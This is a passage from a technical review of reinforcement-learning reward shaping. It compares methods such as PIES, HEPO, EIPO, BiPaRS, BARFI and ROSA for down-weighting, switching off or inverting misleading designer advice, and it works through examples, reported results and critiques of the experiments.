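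Standard bandit algorithms assume that each option's average return stays the same. Here the policy based on Q is still learning, so its early returns understate what it will eventually achieve. Advice that leads quickly to a mediocre result can look better for a long time, and an algorithm that mostly picks the option with the best returns so far may never give Q enough episodes to improve. Satsangi and Behboudian similarly say that Hu and colleagues' incremental meta-gradient does not account for returns that change as the agent learns.

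They propose three rules:

- LPIES ("lazy") tosses a coin each episode until the average return from following the advice drops below the average from following Q, and then abandons the advice permanently.
- RPIES ("racing") also tosses a coin, but uses a neural network to predict each option's future returns. It drops the advice only when an upper estimate of the advice's value is below a lower estimate of Q's.
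- UPIES follows whichever option has the higher upper estimate, so it can spend most of its episodes on advice that looks promising.

The networks in RPIES and UPIES can predict only returns that stay level or rise with practice. No rule eliminates Q, although UPIES may choose it only rarely while the advice looks better.

In the two-action task, following the bad advice earns no reward, so LPIES would drop it almost as soon as the other policy found A. Partly good advice is harder to handle. Satsangi and Behboudian tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with a reward of 100 for reaching the far corner, a penalty of 0.1 per step and a limit of 2,000 steps. "Friendly" advice led the agent to a nearer corner worth 5. A bandit rule that usually picks the option with the best past average kept following it. UPIES found the better goal almost as quickly as an agent with no advice, and RPIES found it more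 slowly.

LPIES could also be slow in such a case. An episode that runs out of time has a return of −200, compared with about 96 for a direct route to the far corner and about 3 for the friendly advice. The Q policy would therefore need just over two later successes for each early failure to bring its average return above that of the advice.

When the advice was adversarial and rewarded moves away from the goal, LPIES ignored it from the start. Agents using the other two rules were slightly distracted but recovered. All three rules sped up learning when the advice was good. In cart-pole, where the advice came from a trained agent, learning was fastest with UPIES. Satsangi and Behboudian tried only UPIES in Pong, where an agent using it needed fewer episodes than one without advice.

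At least on small tasks, these results resolve the main objection to the fixed schedule. The theory behind RPIES and UPIES is weaker. It assumes that practising one option does not change the returns of the other, but advice helps because Q learns from the episodes the advice directs. RPIES also treats successive network predictions as independent samples, even though the networks train on overlapping data. Satsangi and Behboudian acknowledge that their handling of uncertainty could improve.

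All three rules also treat the advice as a whole. If it is excellent in one half of a maze and wrong in the other, the agent keeps or loses all of it. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest, as future work, applying UPIES to each state and action, which would bring back much of the estimation that PIES avoided.

### Improvement instead of invariance

PIES protects the best policy in the long run. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025; earlier version presented at NeurIPS 2024) argue that this is the wrong thing to protect. Designers add shaping to get a better policy than the true reward would produce on the same training budget, and a guarantee about the optimum does not ensure that. Hu and colleagues had also argued this when reviewers criticised BiPaRS for lacking policy invariance.

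Lee and colleagues report that potential-based shaping did no better than the true reward alone across 29 simulated robot tasks. This was a weak test of potentials, because they used the designer's shaping reward as the potential. A reward for a single step may include penalties for effort and bonuses for posture, and doesn't necessarily measure how promising a state is.

HEPO aims for improvement directly. Alongside the true return J(π) of a policy π, let H(π) be its expected discounted sum of shaping rewards. Let π_H be the heuristic policy, which trains on the shaping reward alone. HEPO seeks to

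maximise over π: J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to give it a price, the Lagrange multiplier α:

L(π,α) = J(π) + H(π) + α[J(π) − J(π_H)]

The algorithm maximises L over π and minimises it over α ≥ 0. If π earns less true reward than π_H, the bracketed term is negative and raising α lowers L without limit, so the maximising policy must satisfy the constraint. If π earns more, the minimising α is zero.

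For a fixed α, the term αJ(π_H) does not depend on π. The policy therefore maximises (1 + α)J(π) + H(π), which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

(1 + α)r + f

Dividing a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best, so this is equivalent to r + f/(1 + α). HEPO thus learns a single shaping weight, 1/(1 + α), for all states and actions. The weight starts at 1, can shrink towards zero, and is never negative.

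The derivative of L with respect to α is J(π) − J(π_H), so gradient descent with step size η gives

α ← max(0, α − η[J(π) − J(π_H)])

When π earns less true reward than the heuristic policy, α rises and the true reward gets more weight, and α falls again once π earns more than the heuristic policy.

### Two policies, one set of data

HEPO collects half of each batch with π and half with π_H and trains both policies on the whole batch, because training them separately would double the experience needed. Both use PPO, whose updates rely on advantages, estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The update for π uses the shaping advantage plus (1 + α) times the true-reward advantage, while the update for π_H uses the shaping advantage alone. Each update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action, to correct for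 actions that the other policy chose.

The same batch provides the estimate of J(π) − J(π_H) used to update α. The performance difference lemma expresses this difference as the expected sum of π_H's advantages along the paths that π takes. Swapping the policies and changing the sign gives a second estimate, and HEPO averages the two. The estimates can still be erratic, so Lee and colleagues take the median of the last eight before each update.

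Sharing data may matter as much as the constraint. If the heuristic policy happens to find a way to open a drawer, π can learn from that success immediately. When Lee and colleagues had the policies take turns collecting data instead, performance dropped in the middle of training and did not catch up.

### A constraint that bad advice satisfies

In the two-action task, the heuristic policy learns to pick B, which earns no true reward. The constraint then requires only that π earn at least zero true reward, which every policy does. Always picking B has a combined return of 2, compared with 1 for always picking A, so always picking B is the exact solution to HEPO's problem.

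Avoiding B would take a multiplier above 1:

| Multiplier α | Equivalent shaping weight | Reward for A | Reward for B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2 | B |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | A |

Lee and colleagues start α at zero, and it stays there in this example. Suppose both policies begin by picking A half the time and take one gradient step of size 1. The combined reward lowers the probability of A to 0.438 for π, while the shaping reward alone lowers it to 0.378 for the heuristic policy. Since π still earns more true reward than the heuristic policy, the update would lower α, but α is already at its lower limit. The same thing happens at every later step, as both policies approach B, with the heuristic policy always closer to it.

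A higher starting value of α only postpones the failure. With α at 3, π learns to pick A and earns 1 while the heuristic policy earns 0. This more than satisfies the constraint, so α falls by about 0.01 per update at the published step size. After about 200 updates, α drops below 1 and B becomes the better action again. Lee and colleagues found that the starting value made little difference on three robot tasks, but those tasks had useful shaping rewards.

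The problem is more general than this example. Suppose training reaches the true maximum for both policies, and π maximises the plain sum J + H. Then π_H cannot have a higher sum:

J(π) + H(π) ≥ J(π_H) + H(π_H)

But π_H has the highest possible shaping return, so H(π_H) ≥ H(π). Adding the two inequalities gives J(π) ≥ J(π_H), so the best policy for the plain sum always satisfies HEPO's constraint, with α at zero.

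With perfect training, then, HEPO has the same solution as plain addition and offers no extra protection against misleading shaping. Its constraint can help only when training is imperfect, for example if π gets stuck in a poor policy that the heuristic policy has avoided. That is common in robotics, so the method may still be very useful there. But HEPO guarantees only that π does at least as well, in true return, as an agent that follows the advice completely, so the guarantee weakens as the advice gets worse.

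### A reference trained on the true reward

HEPO adapts EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), an earlier method whose constraint does exclude B. Chen, Hong and colleagues designed EIPO for novelty bonuses in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). It maximises the same kind of sum, but requires the policy to earn as much true reward as the best policy for the true reward alone. A policy that met this condition exactly would be optimal for the real task.

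Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the true reward and uses its current return as the standard. In the two-action task, that reference policy learns to pick A. If the first policy is drawn towards B, its return falls below the reference policy's, and α rises until it passes 1 and the first policy turns back to A.

EIPO also trains its two policies on shared data, but only one collects experience at a time. In one stage the reference policy acts and the mixed policy learns, and in the other stage they swap roles. Switching at every update hurt performance, so EIPO switches when the current stage stops improving its objective. It updates α only after a stage that trains the mixed policy. Each stage uses data from one policy to estimate the other's return, which works only while the two behave similarly.

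Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. A novelty bonus helps a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, but hurts performance in James Bond. EIPO did as well as the better option, using the bonus or leaving it out, in both games.

With sparse rewards, however, a policy trained on the true reward may learn nothing. Its return stays near zero, and EIPO's constraint becomes as easy to satisfy as HEPO's is under bad advice. When Lee and colleagues used this policy as HEPO's reference on three robot tasks, HEPO's performance fell notably, sometimes below that of agents trained only on the shaping reward. HEPO also did better than EIPO on Montezuma's Revenge, where it needed a fifth as many frames to match the level that PPO with the same bonus reaches after 2 billion.

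The choice between HEPO and EIPO depends on which reference policy is likely to be competent. HEPO is the better choice when the shaping is good and the true reward is very sparse. EIPO gives more protection if the agent can learn the task unaided and the advice is suspect.

### What HEPO achieved on robot tasks

Lee and colleagues' main test used nine tasks from IsaacGym, a robot simulator, and 20 from a benchmark in which two robot hands manipulate objects. The tasks included walking, flying, opening doors and stacking blocks. The true reward was usually progress towards a destination, or 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The shaping rewards were the carefully engineered ones that came with the benchmarks.

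With five training runs per task, HEPO had a 62% chance of earning more true reward than PPO trained on the shaping reward alone, and the confidence interval lay above 50%. None of the other methods beat that baseline. Training on the plain sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than the baseline. Agents trained on the true reward alone generally did worse than those trained with shaping, though EIPO did better than agents trained on the true reward alone.

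The last two results show that HEPO can outperform plain addition in practice even though the two have the same solution in theory. But they provide little evidence about misleading advice, because many of these shaping rewards already reward progress on the task. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the true reward is forward progress, and the shaping reward adds terms for staying upright, heading the right way and saving energy. The shaping reward for opening a cabinet includes a term for how far the drawer has moved. An agent that follows such advice completely will usually do fairly well, so HEPO's constraint sets a meaningful standard.

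### Rewards written by non-experts

In a second experiment, which used rougher rewards, Lee and colleagues asked 12 graduate students with varying experience in machine learning and robotics to write shaping rewards for the cabinet task. Each student trained an agent on their reward, watched videos of the result and revised the reward. One group of students used HEPO and the other used PPO. Half of such a small sample could easily suit one algorithm by chance, so the researchers then trained both algorithms on all 12 final rewards.

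They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and PPO with the benchmark's original reward gets 1. The table gives the mean of the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of outliers, and the chance of beating PPO with the student's reward alone:

| Method | Score | Chance of beating PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the shaping reward | 0.44 | 50% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |
| HuRL, which changes the weight of the shaping on a schedule | 0.00 | 33% |
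| Shaping reward used as a potential | 0.00 | 22% |

HEPO did significantly better than PPO on nine of the 12 rewards, and its overall score came close to that of the expert reward. This is the best evidence for HEPO, because designers need help when they design rewards hastily.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the constraint, because HEPO received the true reward and the PPO agents did not, and the comparison leaves out agents trained on the sum of the true and shaping rewards. Some of the improvement might have come from rewarding the agent for opening the cabinet.

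The students' mistakes were also mostly mild. Three of the rewards on which PPO fell short had nearly the same terms as the original but in different sizes. One student, for example, set the penalty for large movements to 1 instead of the original 7.5. HEPO scored close to 1 or higher on all three.

Two other rewards had a more serious error. Their distance terms had the wrong sign, so they rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet. These two come closest to misleading shaping, but the error affected only one term in each. The overall averages also combine them with the other ten rewards. Across all 12, HEPO's and PPO's scores on the same reward had a correlation of 0.9. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that better shaping will improve HEPO's performance. It also means that HEPO tended to do worst where the shaping was worst, as its constraint would lead one to expect.

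The cabinet task would be a poor test of completely wrong advice. Its true reward is 1 for an open drawer and 0 otherwise, and the zero scores for potential-based shaping suggest that agents learn little from this reward without help. A proper test would use a task that an agent can learn from the true reward alone, with shaping that is wrong throughout. Lee and colleagues did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy.

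## Whether learned weights switch off misleading shaping in experiments

In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS with advice that was wrong throughout, which Lee and colleagues never did with HEPO. The test used cart-pole, a small standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. An episode ended after 200 steps, or sooner if the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart left its track. The true reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. The agent chose between two pushes in the discrete version, and also chose how hard to push in the continuous version.

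Each method trained for 1.2 million steps, and results were averaged over 20 runs. The baselines were PPO without shaping, plain addition and dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). A reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper objected to DPBA because of its known flaw, and Bahrpeyma places it in the lowest of five classes of guarantee, although its inventors had claimed the highest. Plain addition is therefore the only sound baseline that applies the advice.

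The first experiment used a helpful shaping reward. The agent received 0.1 whenever it pushed the cart towards the side on which the pole was leaning, which helps to bring the pole upright. In the discrete version, PPO kept the pole up for about 170 steps without shaping and for nearly 200 with it, whichever method applied the shaping. In the continuous version, the outer loop correctly raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5 with the one-step meta-gradient and to 1.8 with the incremental one.

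### Reversed advice on cart-pole

Hu and colleagues then penalised the agent by 0.1 each time the pole's lean became smaller, which encourages it to let the pole fall. If half of the pushes in a well-balanced episode reduce the lean, the agent loses about 9 in shaping over 200 steps at the experiment's discount rate of 0.999. It loses only about 1 if it lets the pole fall straight away. The weight would have to drop below about 0.11 for balancing to give a higher return. A weight just under 0.5, which is enough in the two-action task, would be too high here.

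Agents trained with plain addition or DPBA did badly from start to finish, while BiPaRS largely recovered. The table gives the approximate number of steps per episode that agents reached, along with the results of a later test with random shaping:

| Shaping | Version | PPO without shaping | BiPaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Continuous | 180 | 130 with explicit mapping, close to 180 with either meta-gradient |
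| Reversed | Discrete | 170 | Above 170 with either meta-gradient |
| Random | Continuous | 180 | 170 at best |
| Random | Discrete | 170 | 150 at best |

Explicit mapping did worst on the continuous task with reversed advice. This is consistent with its formula, which can push a weight in the wrong direction.

The weights went past zero and became negative, and a reviewer noticed that one plot went down to −100. At that weight, every push that reduces the lean earns a reward of 10, while dropping the pole still brings a penalty of only 1. The inner loop then trains almost entirely on the reverse of the designer's shaping reward, and the true reward matters mainly through the outer loop.

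Recovery may be harder than the experiment suggests for a designer who doesn't know that the advice is bad. Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate of the weights fiftyfold for the reversed and random tests, from 0.00001 to 0.0005, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. At the lower rate, the average weights in the continuous version moved by only 0.5 and 0.8 during the whole first experiment. A fall of 0.8 would have left the weight at 0.2, still above the rough threshold of 0.11. This is only an extrapolation, since the gradients in the two tests differ, but the Adam optimiser rescales gradients, so the learning rate largely determines how far the weights can move.

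The other choice was to show only the final level of unshaped PPO, plotted as a horizontal line. Hu and colleagues considered it meaningless to compare learning curves because bad advice inevitably hurts training. But a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is has to decide whether to use it at all, and the natural comparison for that decision is PPO's full learning curve. A method that matches PPO's final level may still have taken longer to reach it because of the bad advice.

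### A fresh agent with the learned weights

In a second test, Hu and colleagues froze the weight functions that BiPaRS had learned from the reversed advice and used them to train new policies. The new agents learned much faster than the first ones and ended with better policies than PPO without shaping.

The new agents' advantage over PPO is the clearest evidence that inverting the advice helped. If the outer loop had only learned weights of zero, these agents would have trained on the true reward alone and should have done about as well as PPO. They did better because the frozen weights turned a penalty for correct pushes into a dense reward.

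It is less clear how much the designer's advice contributed to this. The cart-pole tests put no limits on the weights, so the weight network could produce much of the reward itself. A reviewer asked for a baseline in which the shaping reward is 1 everywhere and the weights start at 0, so that any shaping would come from the learned weights. Hu and colleagues replied with a run that started the weights at 0 but apparently kept the informative shaping reward, and the reviewer pointed out that this was a different test. The published paper does not include the baseline the reviewer requested.

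### Random advice

The third test used shaping rewards drawn at random from between −1 and 1, which could be ten times as large as the rewards in the other tests. They were wrong about as often as they were right, so giving every state the same negative weight would gain nothing. The outer loop had to learn either weights near zero or which states happened to have useful values. The second is difficult for a network with hidden layers of only 16 and 8 units. Hu and colleagues note that similar states and actions could have opposite shaping rewards, which might leave an algorithm stuck.

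With random advice, the test in which switching off mattered most, BiPaRS again did better than plain addition and DPBA. But in both versions of the task, its best score stayed below what PPO reached without any shaping, so a designer would have done better to delete the advice.

The gaps are only 10 to 20 steps out of 200, and a reviewer complained that the cart-pole plots had no error bars. Hu and colleagues also don't specify whether each state kept the same random reward or received a new one on every visit. If the rewards were new on every visit, the shaping would average out to zero and do harm only by adding noise, which is a milder problem than consistently misleading rewards.

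### BARFI with good and bad advice

Three years later, Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on a version of cart-pole where the true reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up and the highest score is 500. They based the shaping rewards on a proportional-derivative controller, a simple engineering rule, which they tuned until it balanced the pole as well as possible. The good shaping reward gave the agent 5 for choosing the same push as the controller and −1 for choosing the other. The bad one reversed the signs, giving −5 for the same push and 1 for the other.

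On MountainCar, the good advice rewarded the agent for pushing in the direction in which the car was already moving, a strategy known to work. The other shaping reward was simply the car's speed, which is only loosely related to getting out of the valley. The table gives average scores with their margins of error:

| Method | Cart-pole, good advice | Cart-pole, reversed advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, reward for speed |
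|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 ± 9.4 | 475.5 ± 15.5 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.90 ± 0.1 |
| Plain addition | 498.9 ± 1.0 | 9.04 ± 0.2 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.63 ± 0.1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 8.98 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |

Plain addition fails with reversed advice for the same reason as in Hu and colleagues' test. Following the controller earns 1 − 5 = −4 per step, while opposing it earns 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent earns more by letting the pole fall after nine steps. BARFI scored almost as well with reversed advice as with good advice, and the difference is smaller than the margins of error. With good advice, it scored slightly below plain addition.

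The table has no row for an agent trained on the true reward alone. This is a serious gap on cart-pole, because a reward of 1 per step is dense and an agent can probably learn the task from it. BARFI could therefore have scored 475.5 by using the reversed advice, since a weight of −1 in every state would restore the good advice exactly, or by ignoring it, since a weight of 0 would leave only the true reward. Gupta and colleagues write that BARFI disregards misleading rewards, but they plot the learned weights only for their grid worlds, so we can't tell which happened on cart-pole.

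The reward for speed is more informative because it is the only one in the table that is imperfect in an ordinary way, neither right nor reversed. With this reward, BARFI reached the top in 90% of episodes, compared with 63% for plain addition, a difference of about twice the combined margin of error.

### Why potential-based shaping failed with good advice

The bottom row of the table looks backwards, since potential-based shaping scored 500 with reversed advice and about 9 with good advice. Gupta and colleagues offered potential-based shaping as a rival, and because there is no agreed way to turn advice about actions into a potential, they used the shaping reward f itself as one:

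γf(s',a') − f(s,a)

They attribute the poor result with good advice to the discount. An agent that agrees with the controller twice in a row receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, which they say might deter it from good actions. They add that this reward can be positive when the advice is reversed. But the agent also earns a true reward of 1 on every step, so a penalty of 0.05 seems far too small to lower the score from 500 to 9.

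A larger effect appears when we add up the shaping over the rest of the episode. As with any potential, the intermediate terms cancel, and what remains is −f(s,a) for the action the agent takes now:

| Action now | Total shaping with good advice | Total shaping with reversed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the controller | −5 | 5 |
| Disagrees | 1 | −1 |

With good advice, agreeing with the controller thus earns the agent 6 less than disagreeing, whatever it does later. A single wrong push rarely topples the pole, so it usually loses the agent less than 6 in true reward, and the agent learns to oppose the controller. With reversed advice, the agent gets a bonus of 6 for agreeing. The formula reverses whatever advice it is given, which explains why 8.98 is so close to the 9.04 that plain addition scored with reversed advice.

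The agents in this experiment apparently did not add the potential back before choosing an action, so their scores are not evidence against potential-based shaping in its correct form. The good advice on MountainCar also depends on the action, so it has the same problem.

The speed reward depends only on the state, so it is a valid potential, and using it as one leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. A score of 0.00 is therefore roughly what we would expect from an agent with no shaping, which partly makes up for the missing baseline. On MountainCar, BARFI seems to have benefited from an imperfect shaping reward, because without shaping the agent would probably never have reached the top.

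### Penalties where the designer put bonuses

In the grid world with a large bonus in the centre, agents trained with plain addition learned to circle the bonus, collecting a lot of shaping reward without solving the task. BARFI learned to reach the goal. The plots for this grid average 40 runs. In a further test with 50 runs per setting, BARFI's results depended heavily on the step sizes for the policy and the learned reward.

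Gupta and colleagues say BARFI ignores the misleading bonus here too, but their plot of the learned weights shows that it goes further and penalises entering the centre.

The designer was right to put the bonus in the centre, which lies on a good route to the goal, but should not have given it on every visit. A negative weight stops the agent from looping, but it also steers the agent away from a useful route. On an open grid this does little harm, since the agent can go around. In the corridor every route passes through the halfway cell, and entering it is worth about 6.6 in later true reward. If the weight on the bonus of 5 fell below about −1.3, the agent would do best to stay out and never reach the goal. The outer loop should then detect the loss of true return, but a small positive weight would have fixed the problem without that risk.

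Another grid test, also with 40 runs, used advice that was right near the goal and wrong near the start. Near the goal, the shaping reward was minus the number of moves still needed (ignoring obstacles), which encourages the agent to get closer. Near the start, the wrong advice was again the right rule with its sign changed, which encourages the agent to stay away. BARFI's learned weights negated the positive rewards near the start and let the agent use the advice near the goal.

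BARFI's last test used a shaping reward of the wrong size. HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, earns true reward for moving forward, and the shaping reward is a small penalty for the force it applies to its joints. With the usual penalty, all the methods learned. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times as large, only the two versions of BARFI made progress on average over 15 runs. The outer loop had one weight for all states, so it needed to learn little more than to set that weight to about a quarter.

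HalfCheetah therefore tests whether a method can reduce the weight of a shaping reward, arguably the most common repair a designer needs. However, all the methods used simple policy-gradient algorithms, with a policy network of 32 hidden units. A stronger learner might have performed well despite the larger penalty, even without learned weights.

### What ROSA's tests measured

Mguni and colleagues tested whether ROSA's Shaper puts shaping rewards in useful places. They could not test whether it rejects a designer's misleading rewards, because the Shaper creates its own. The baselines included PPO, two methods that reward the agent for novelty, Zheng and colleagues' 2018 method for learning rewards, and the incremental version of BiPaRS.

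The first maze had an easy goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1. At first, ROSA's Controller went to the easy goal increasingly often. Later it went there less and to the harder goal more, while the Shaper placed rewards along the path to the harder goal. In a version without the switch, where the Shaper had to add shaping in every state, the Controller needed almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5. However, the 0.5 for the easy goal is part of the true reward, so an agent that settles for that goal has explored too little rather than been misled by shaping.

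A second maze had two rooms joined by a gateway, with a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.01 everywhere else. Mguni and colleagues report that only ROSA solved the maze, and that its shaping was concentrated around the gateway.

The third came closer to testing misleading shaping. A novelty bonus would draw an agent into a large part of the maze that contained no reward. An agent that received such a bonus directly spent its time exploring there, whereas ROSA's Shaper learned to put its rewards elsewhere, and ROSA did better than all the baselines. But ROSA's Controller never receives the novelty bonus, so the result supports keeping the bonus away from the agent that does the task. It doesn't show that a switch can turn off a harmful reward that the agent would otherwise receive.

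ROSA did much better than the best baseline on two of the four larger benchmarks, Cartpole and the Atari game Gravitar, and about as well on the other two, Super Mario and the Atari game Solaris. In Solaris, the scores of both novelty methods started well and then dropped sharply, while ROSA's did not. The description of the experiments doesn't give the number of training runs, so it is hard to judge how stable these differences are.

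Mguni and colleagues could compare ROSA with BiPaRS only on Cartpole, the one task for which they had a hand-made shaping reward to give BiPaRS. ROSA did better without that reward than BiPaRS did with it. This supports using ROSA for sparse rewards, but the researchers don't report giving BiPaRS a harmful reward, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of misleading shaping.

### Ignoring advice or using it in reverse

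Hu and colleagues conclude that their algorithms ignore bad shaping rewards or even turn them into good ones. There is much better evidence that the algorithms turn bad rewards into good ones than that they ignore them. In the reversed cart-pole test, the weights became strongly negative, and new agents benefited from them. BARFI penalised the centre of the grid. In some of Hu and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, the shaping rewarded gentle movements, but BiPaRS led the agents to use more force.

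One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that perfectly reversed advice is still informative and only needs its sign changed. It is therefore the easiest kind of bad advice to repair, though it does the most damage when it is added to the task reward without a learned weight.

Misleading shaping is especially easy to repair with a negative weight when a task has two actions, because advice against one is advice for the other. If there were ten actions, only one of them good, and the shaping rewarded a bad one, a negative weight would rule out that action but give no help in choosing among the other nine. The designer would gain little from inverting the shaping and would mostly need the outer loop to stop it from doing harm.

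Hu and colleagues' random test comes closest to this situation, and in it BiPaRS did not recover the performance of unshaped PPO. One test with noisy advice on a small task is weak evidence, but it suggests that good results with reversed advice do not reliably indicate how well the method can switch advice off.

Limiting the weights to between 0 and 1 would be a simple control to separate the two abilities, because the outer loop could then turn advice down or off but not invert it. Repeating the reversed test with this limit would show whether agents still reach PPO's level, and how much longer they take. None of the three papers reports such a run, and the limits of −1 and 1 in Hu and colleagues' robot tests still allow full inversion.

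### Advice that the tests left out

A reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper was surprised that the experiments concentrated on shaping rewards that were obviously good or obviously bad. The reviewer suggested giving the simulated humanoid a rough but sensible reward, such as one for head height or torso speed, and checking whether BiPaRS uses it better than plain addition does. Hu and colleagues responded to the reviews by adding a cart-pole test in which the shaping reward was good in half of the states and reversed in the other half, but they did not test a rough reward. BARFI's MountainCar experiment, which uses a reward for speed, is the closest either method has come to such a test.

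Subtly wrong advice could be much harder to correct. For example, a designer might reward the agent for holding the pole one degree away from vertical. This looks like good advice for the first few seconds because the pole stays up, but the cart has to keep accelerating to hold a constant lean, and it eventually runs off the track. The failure appears only many steps after the actions that cause it, and the shaping is nearly right about most of those actions. Neither a weight of 0 nor a negative weight suits such advice, and the true return would give the outer loop only a faint signal about where to change the weight.

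The three papers also contain no test designed around advice that is right early in training and wrong later. For example, a reward for speed might get the car out of the valley for the first time but later keep a more skilled agent from finding a quicker route. Methods that learn weights should have an advantage over a fixed weight here, because they can lower the weight once the advice stops helping, but they might lower it too late if it grew large while the advice was useful. A schedule that fades the advice, like the one in PIES, would be the obvious comparison, but none of the three papers uses one as a baseline.

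The rewards written by Lee and colleagues' graduate students and by Wang and colleagues' language model contain more realistic mistakes, which nobody designed to be easy to invert. Testing BiPaRS and BARFI on these rewards would show the methods' practical value better than another test that flips the sign of a good reward.

### Later comparisons

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the tests that gave BiPaRS or BARFI misleading advice. Mguni and colleagues ran BiPaRS themselves, but only as a baseline on Cartpole. Ma and colleagues independently tested ROSA, but neither ROSA nor their own ReLara uses a designer's advice, so that test can't show whether learned weights switch off misleading advice.

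Work from 2025 and 2026 has added more theory and new variants than evidence on this question. Zeng and colleagues describe a version of reward shaping in which the outer loop learns the whole extra reward, so there is no designer's advice to keep or reject. Bahrpeyma's review lists a 2025 method, Reward Training Wheels, in which a teacher adjusts the weights on extra rewards to suit the learner's current ability. The review puts it in the same class as BiPaRS and BARFI, which lack a formal guarantee. For methods in that class, experiments are the only evidence that bad advice will do no lasting harm, and for BiPaRS and BARFI, the methods' inventors ran almost all of those experiments.

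## Whether the weight needs to depend on the state

BiPaRS learns a function that can give each state and action its own weight, so it can keep a shaping reward in regions where it helps and drop it where it does harm. HEPO uses one multiplier for the whole task, which is much easier to learn but can't vary by region. Most of the BiPaRS tests used shaping rewards that were helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, so they give little evidence about which approach is better.

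We can see what a single number gives up by adding a second state to the two-action task. Half of the episodes now start in a left state and half in a right state. Action A still earns a true reward of 1 in both, and B earns 0. In the right state, the designer correctly gives the bonus of 2 to A, but in the left state the designer gives it to B. The table shows how far A's total reward exceeds B's:

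| Weight in left state | Weight in right state | A's lead in left state | A's lead in right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With a single weight z, the two leads are 1 − 2z and 1 + 2z, which always add up to 2. Any z between −0.5 and 0.5 eventually produces the right policy, but no value speeds up learning in both states.

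The outer loop's gradient for a single weight is also very small here. Suppose the policy has a separate parameter for each state, both starting at 0, and all weights start at 1. After one policy step of size 1, the derivative of the true return is about −0.031 with respect to the left weight and 0.030 with respect to the right weight. The derivative for a single weight is the sum of these, about −0.001, so the weight moves towards zero very slowly.

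### Why one number is easier to learn

If the advice is equally good everywhere, the derivatives for different states have the same sign, and a single weight averages out their noise. In the cart-pole tests, the algorithms updated their networks every 20,000 steps. With a separate weight for each of 100 equally visited regions of states, each weight would have had only 200 steps of data per update, and its estimated derivative would have been about ten times as noisy. A neural network falls between a single weight and separate weights, because what it learns in one state also changes its output in similar states. The weight network in these tests had more than 200 parameters.

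A single weight also keeps potential-based shaping safe. It scales the whole potential by the same factor, so it can't create the kind of loop that unequal weights produced in the corridor.

### The single-weight baseline

A reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper suspected that a single weight would have been enough for all of the original experiments, and might even do better. As a simple test, the reviewer suggested averaging the gradient over all the states and actions in a batch and using the average to adjust that weight.

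Hu and colleagues ran this single-weight baseline on the continuous version of cart-pole, once with the helpful shaping and once with the reversed shaping. Both times, it learned better and faster than every other method, including all three versions of BiPaRS. They also found that the weights BiPaRS learned in these tests differed only slightly between states.

A weight network can output the same value in every state, so it can represent any solution the single weight can. The single weight did better because it was easier to learn. Some of the gap may also come from tuning, since the published settings list no separate learning rate for the single weight, and a rate that suits one number may not suit a whole network.

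The good results with reversed advice are therefore not evidence that the weight needs to depend on the state. If a designer suspects that a shaping reward has the wrong sign or size in every state, a single weight for all states is the better choice.

### Advice that is right on one side

The same reviewer proposed a test that a single weight should fail, and Hu and colleagues ran it on the continuous cart-pole task. When the pole leaned right, the agent received 0.1 for an action that reduced the lean. When the pole leaned left, the agent lost 0.1 for such an action. BiPaRS did best on this task, and the single weight did worse than it had with uniform advice.

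The two-state example predicts this result. Cart-pole is symmetrical, so a positive weight helps on the right as much as it hurts on the left, and a negative weight does the opposite. The best single weight is therefore probably near zero, which leaves the agent with little or no shaping.

Hu and colleagues also plotted the weights for 100 states learned by explicit mapping, the one of their methods that needs the least computation. They kept the speeds of the cart and the pole fixed across these states. The weights changed considerably with the cart's position and with the pole's angle.

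This shows that the network learned more than a single number, but not that the weights were right. Whether the advice was good depended only on which way the pole leaned, so the simplest correct map would have two flat halves, one positive and one negative. The changes in the weights with the cart's position might be useful, since the agent also has to keep the cart on its track, or they might be errors. Explicit mapping is also the method whose derivative can have the wrong sign. A more direct check would be to freeze the weights and train a new agent with them, as Hu and colleagues did for the reversed advice.

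The agent's score can't settle this either, because an agent can balance the pole while keeping it tilted slightly to the right, where the advice is good. The cart has to keep accelerating to hold a lean of half a degree, but at the simulator's usual 0.02 seconds per step, it would travel only about 0.7 metres in a 200-step episode, well within the limit of 2.4 metres on each side. An agent could therefore score well by avoiding the states where the advice is bad, even if its weights there were wrong.

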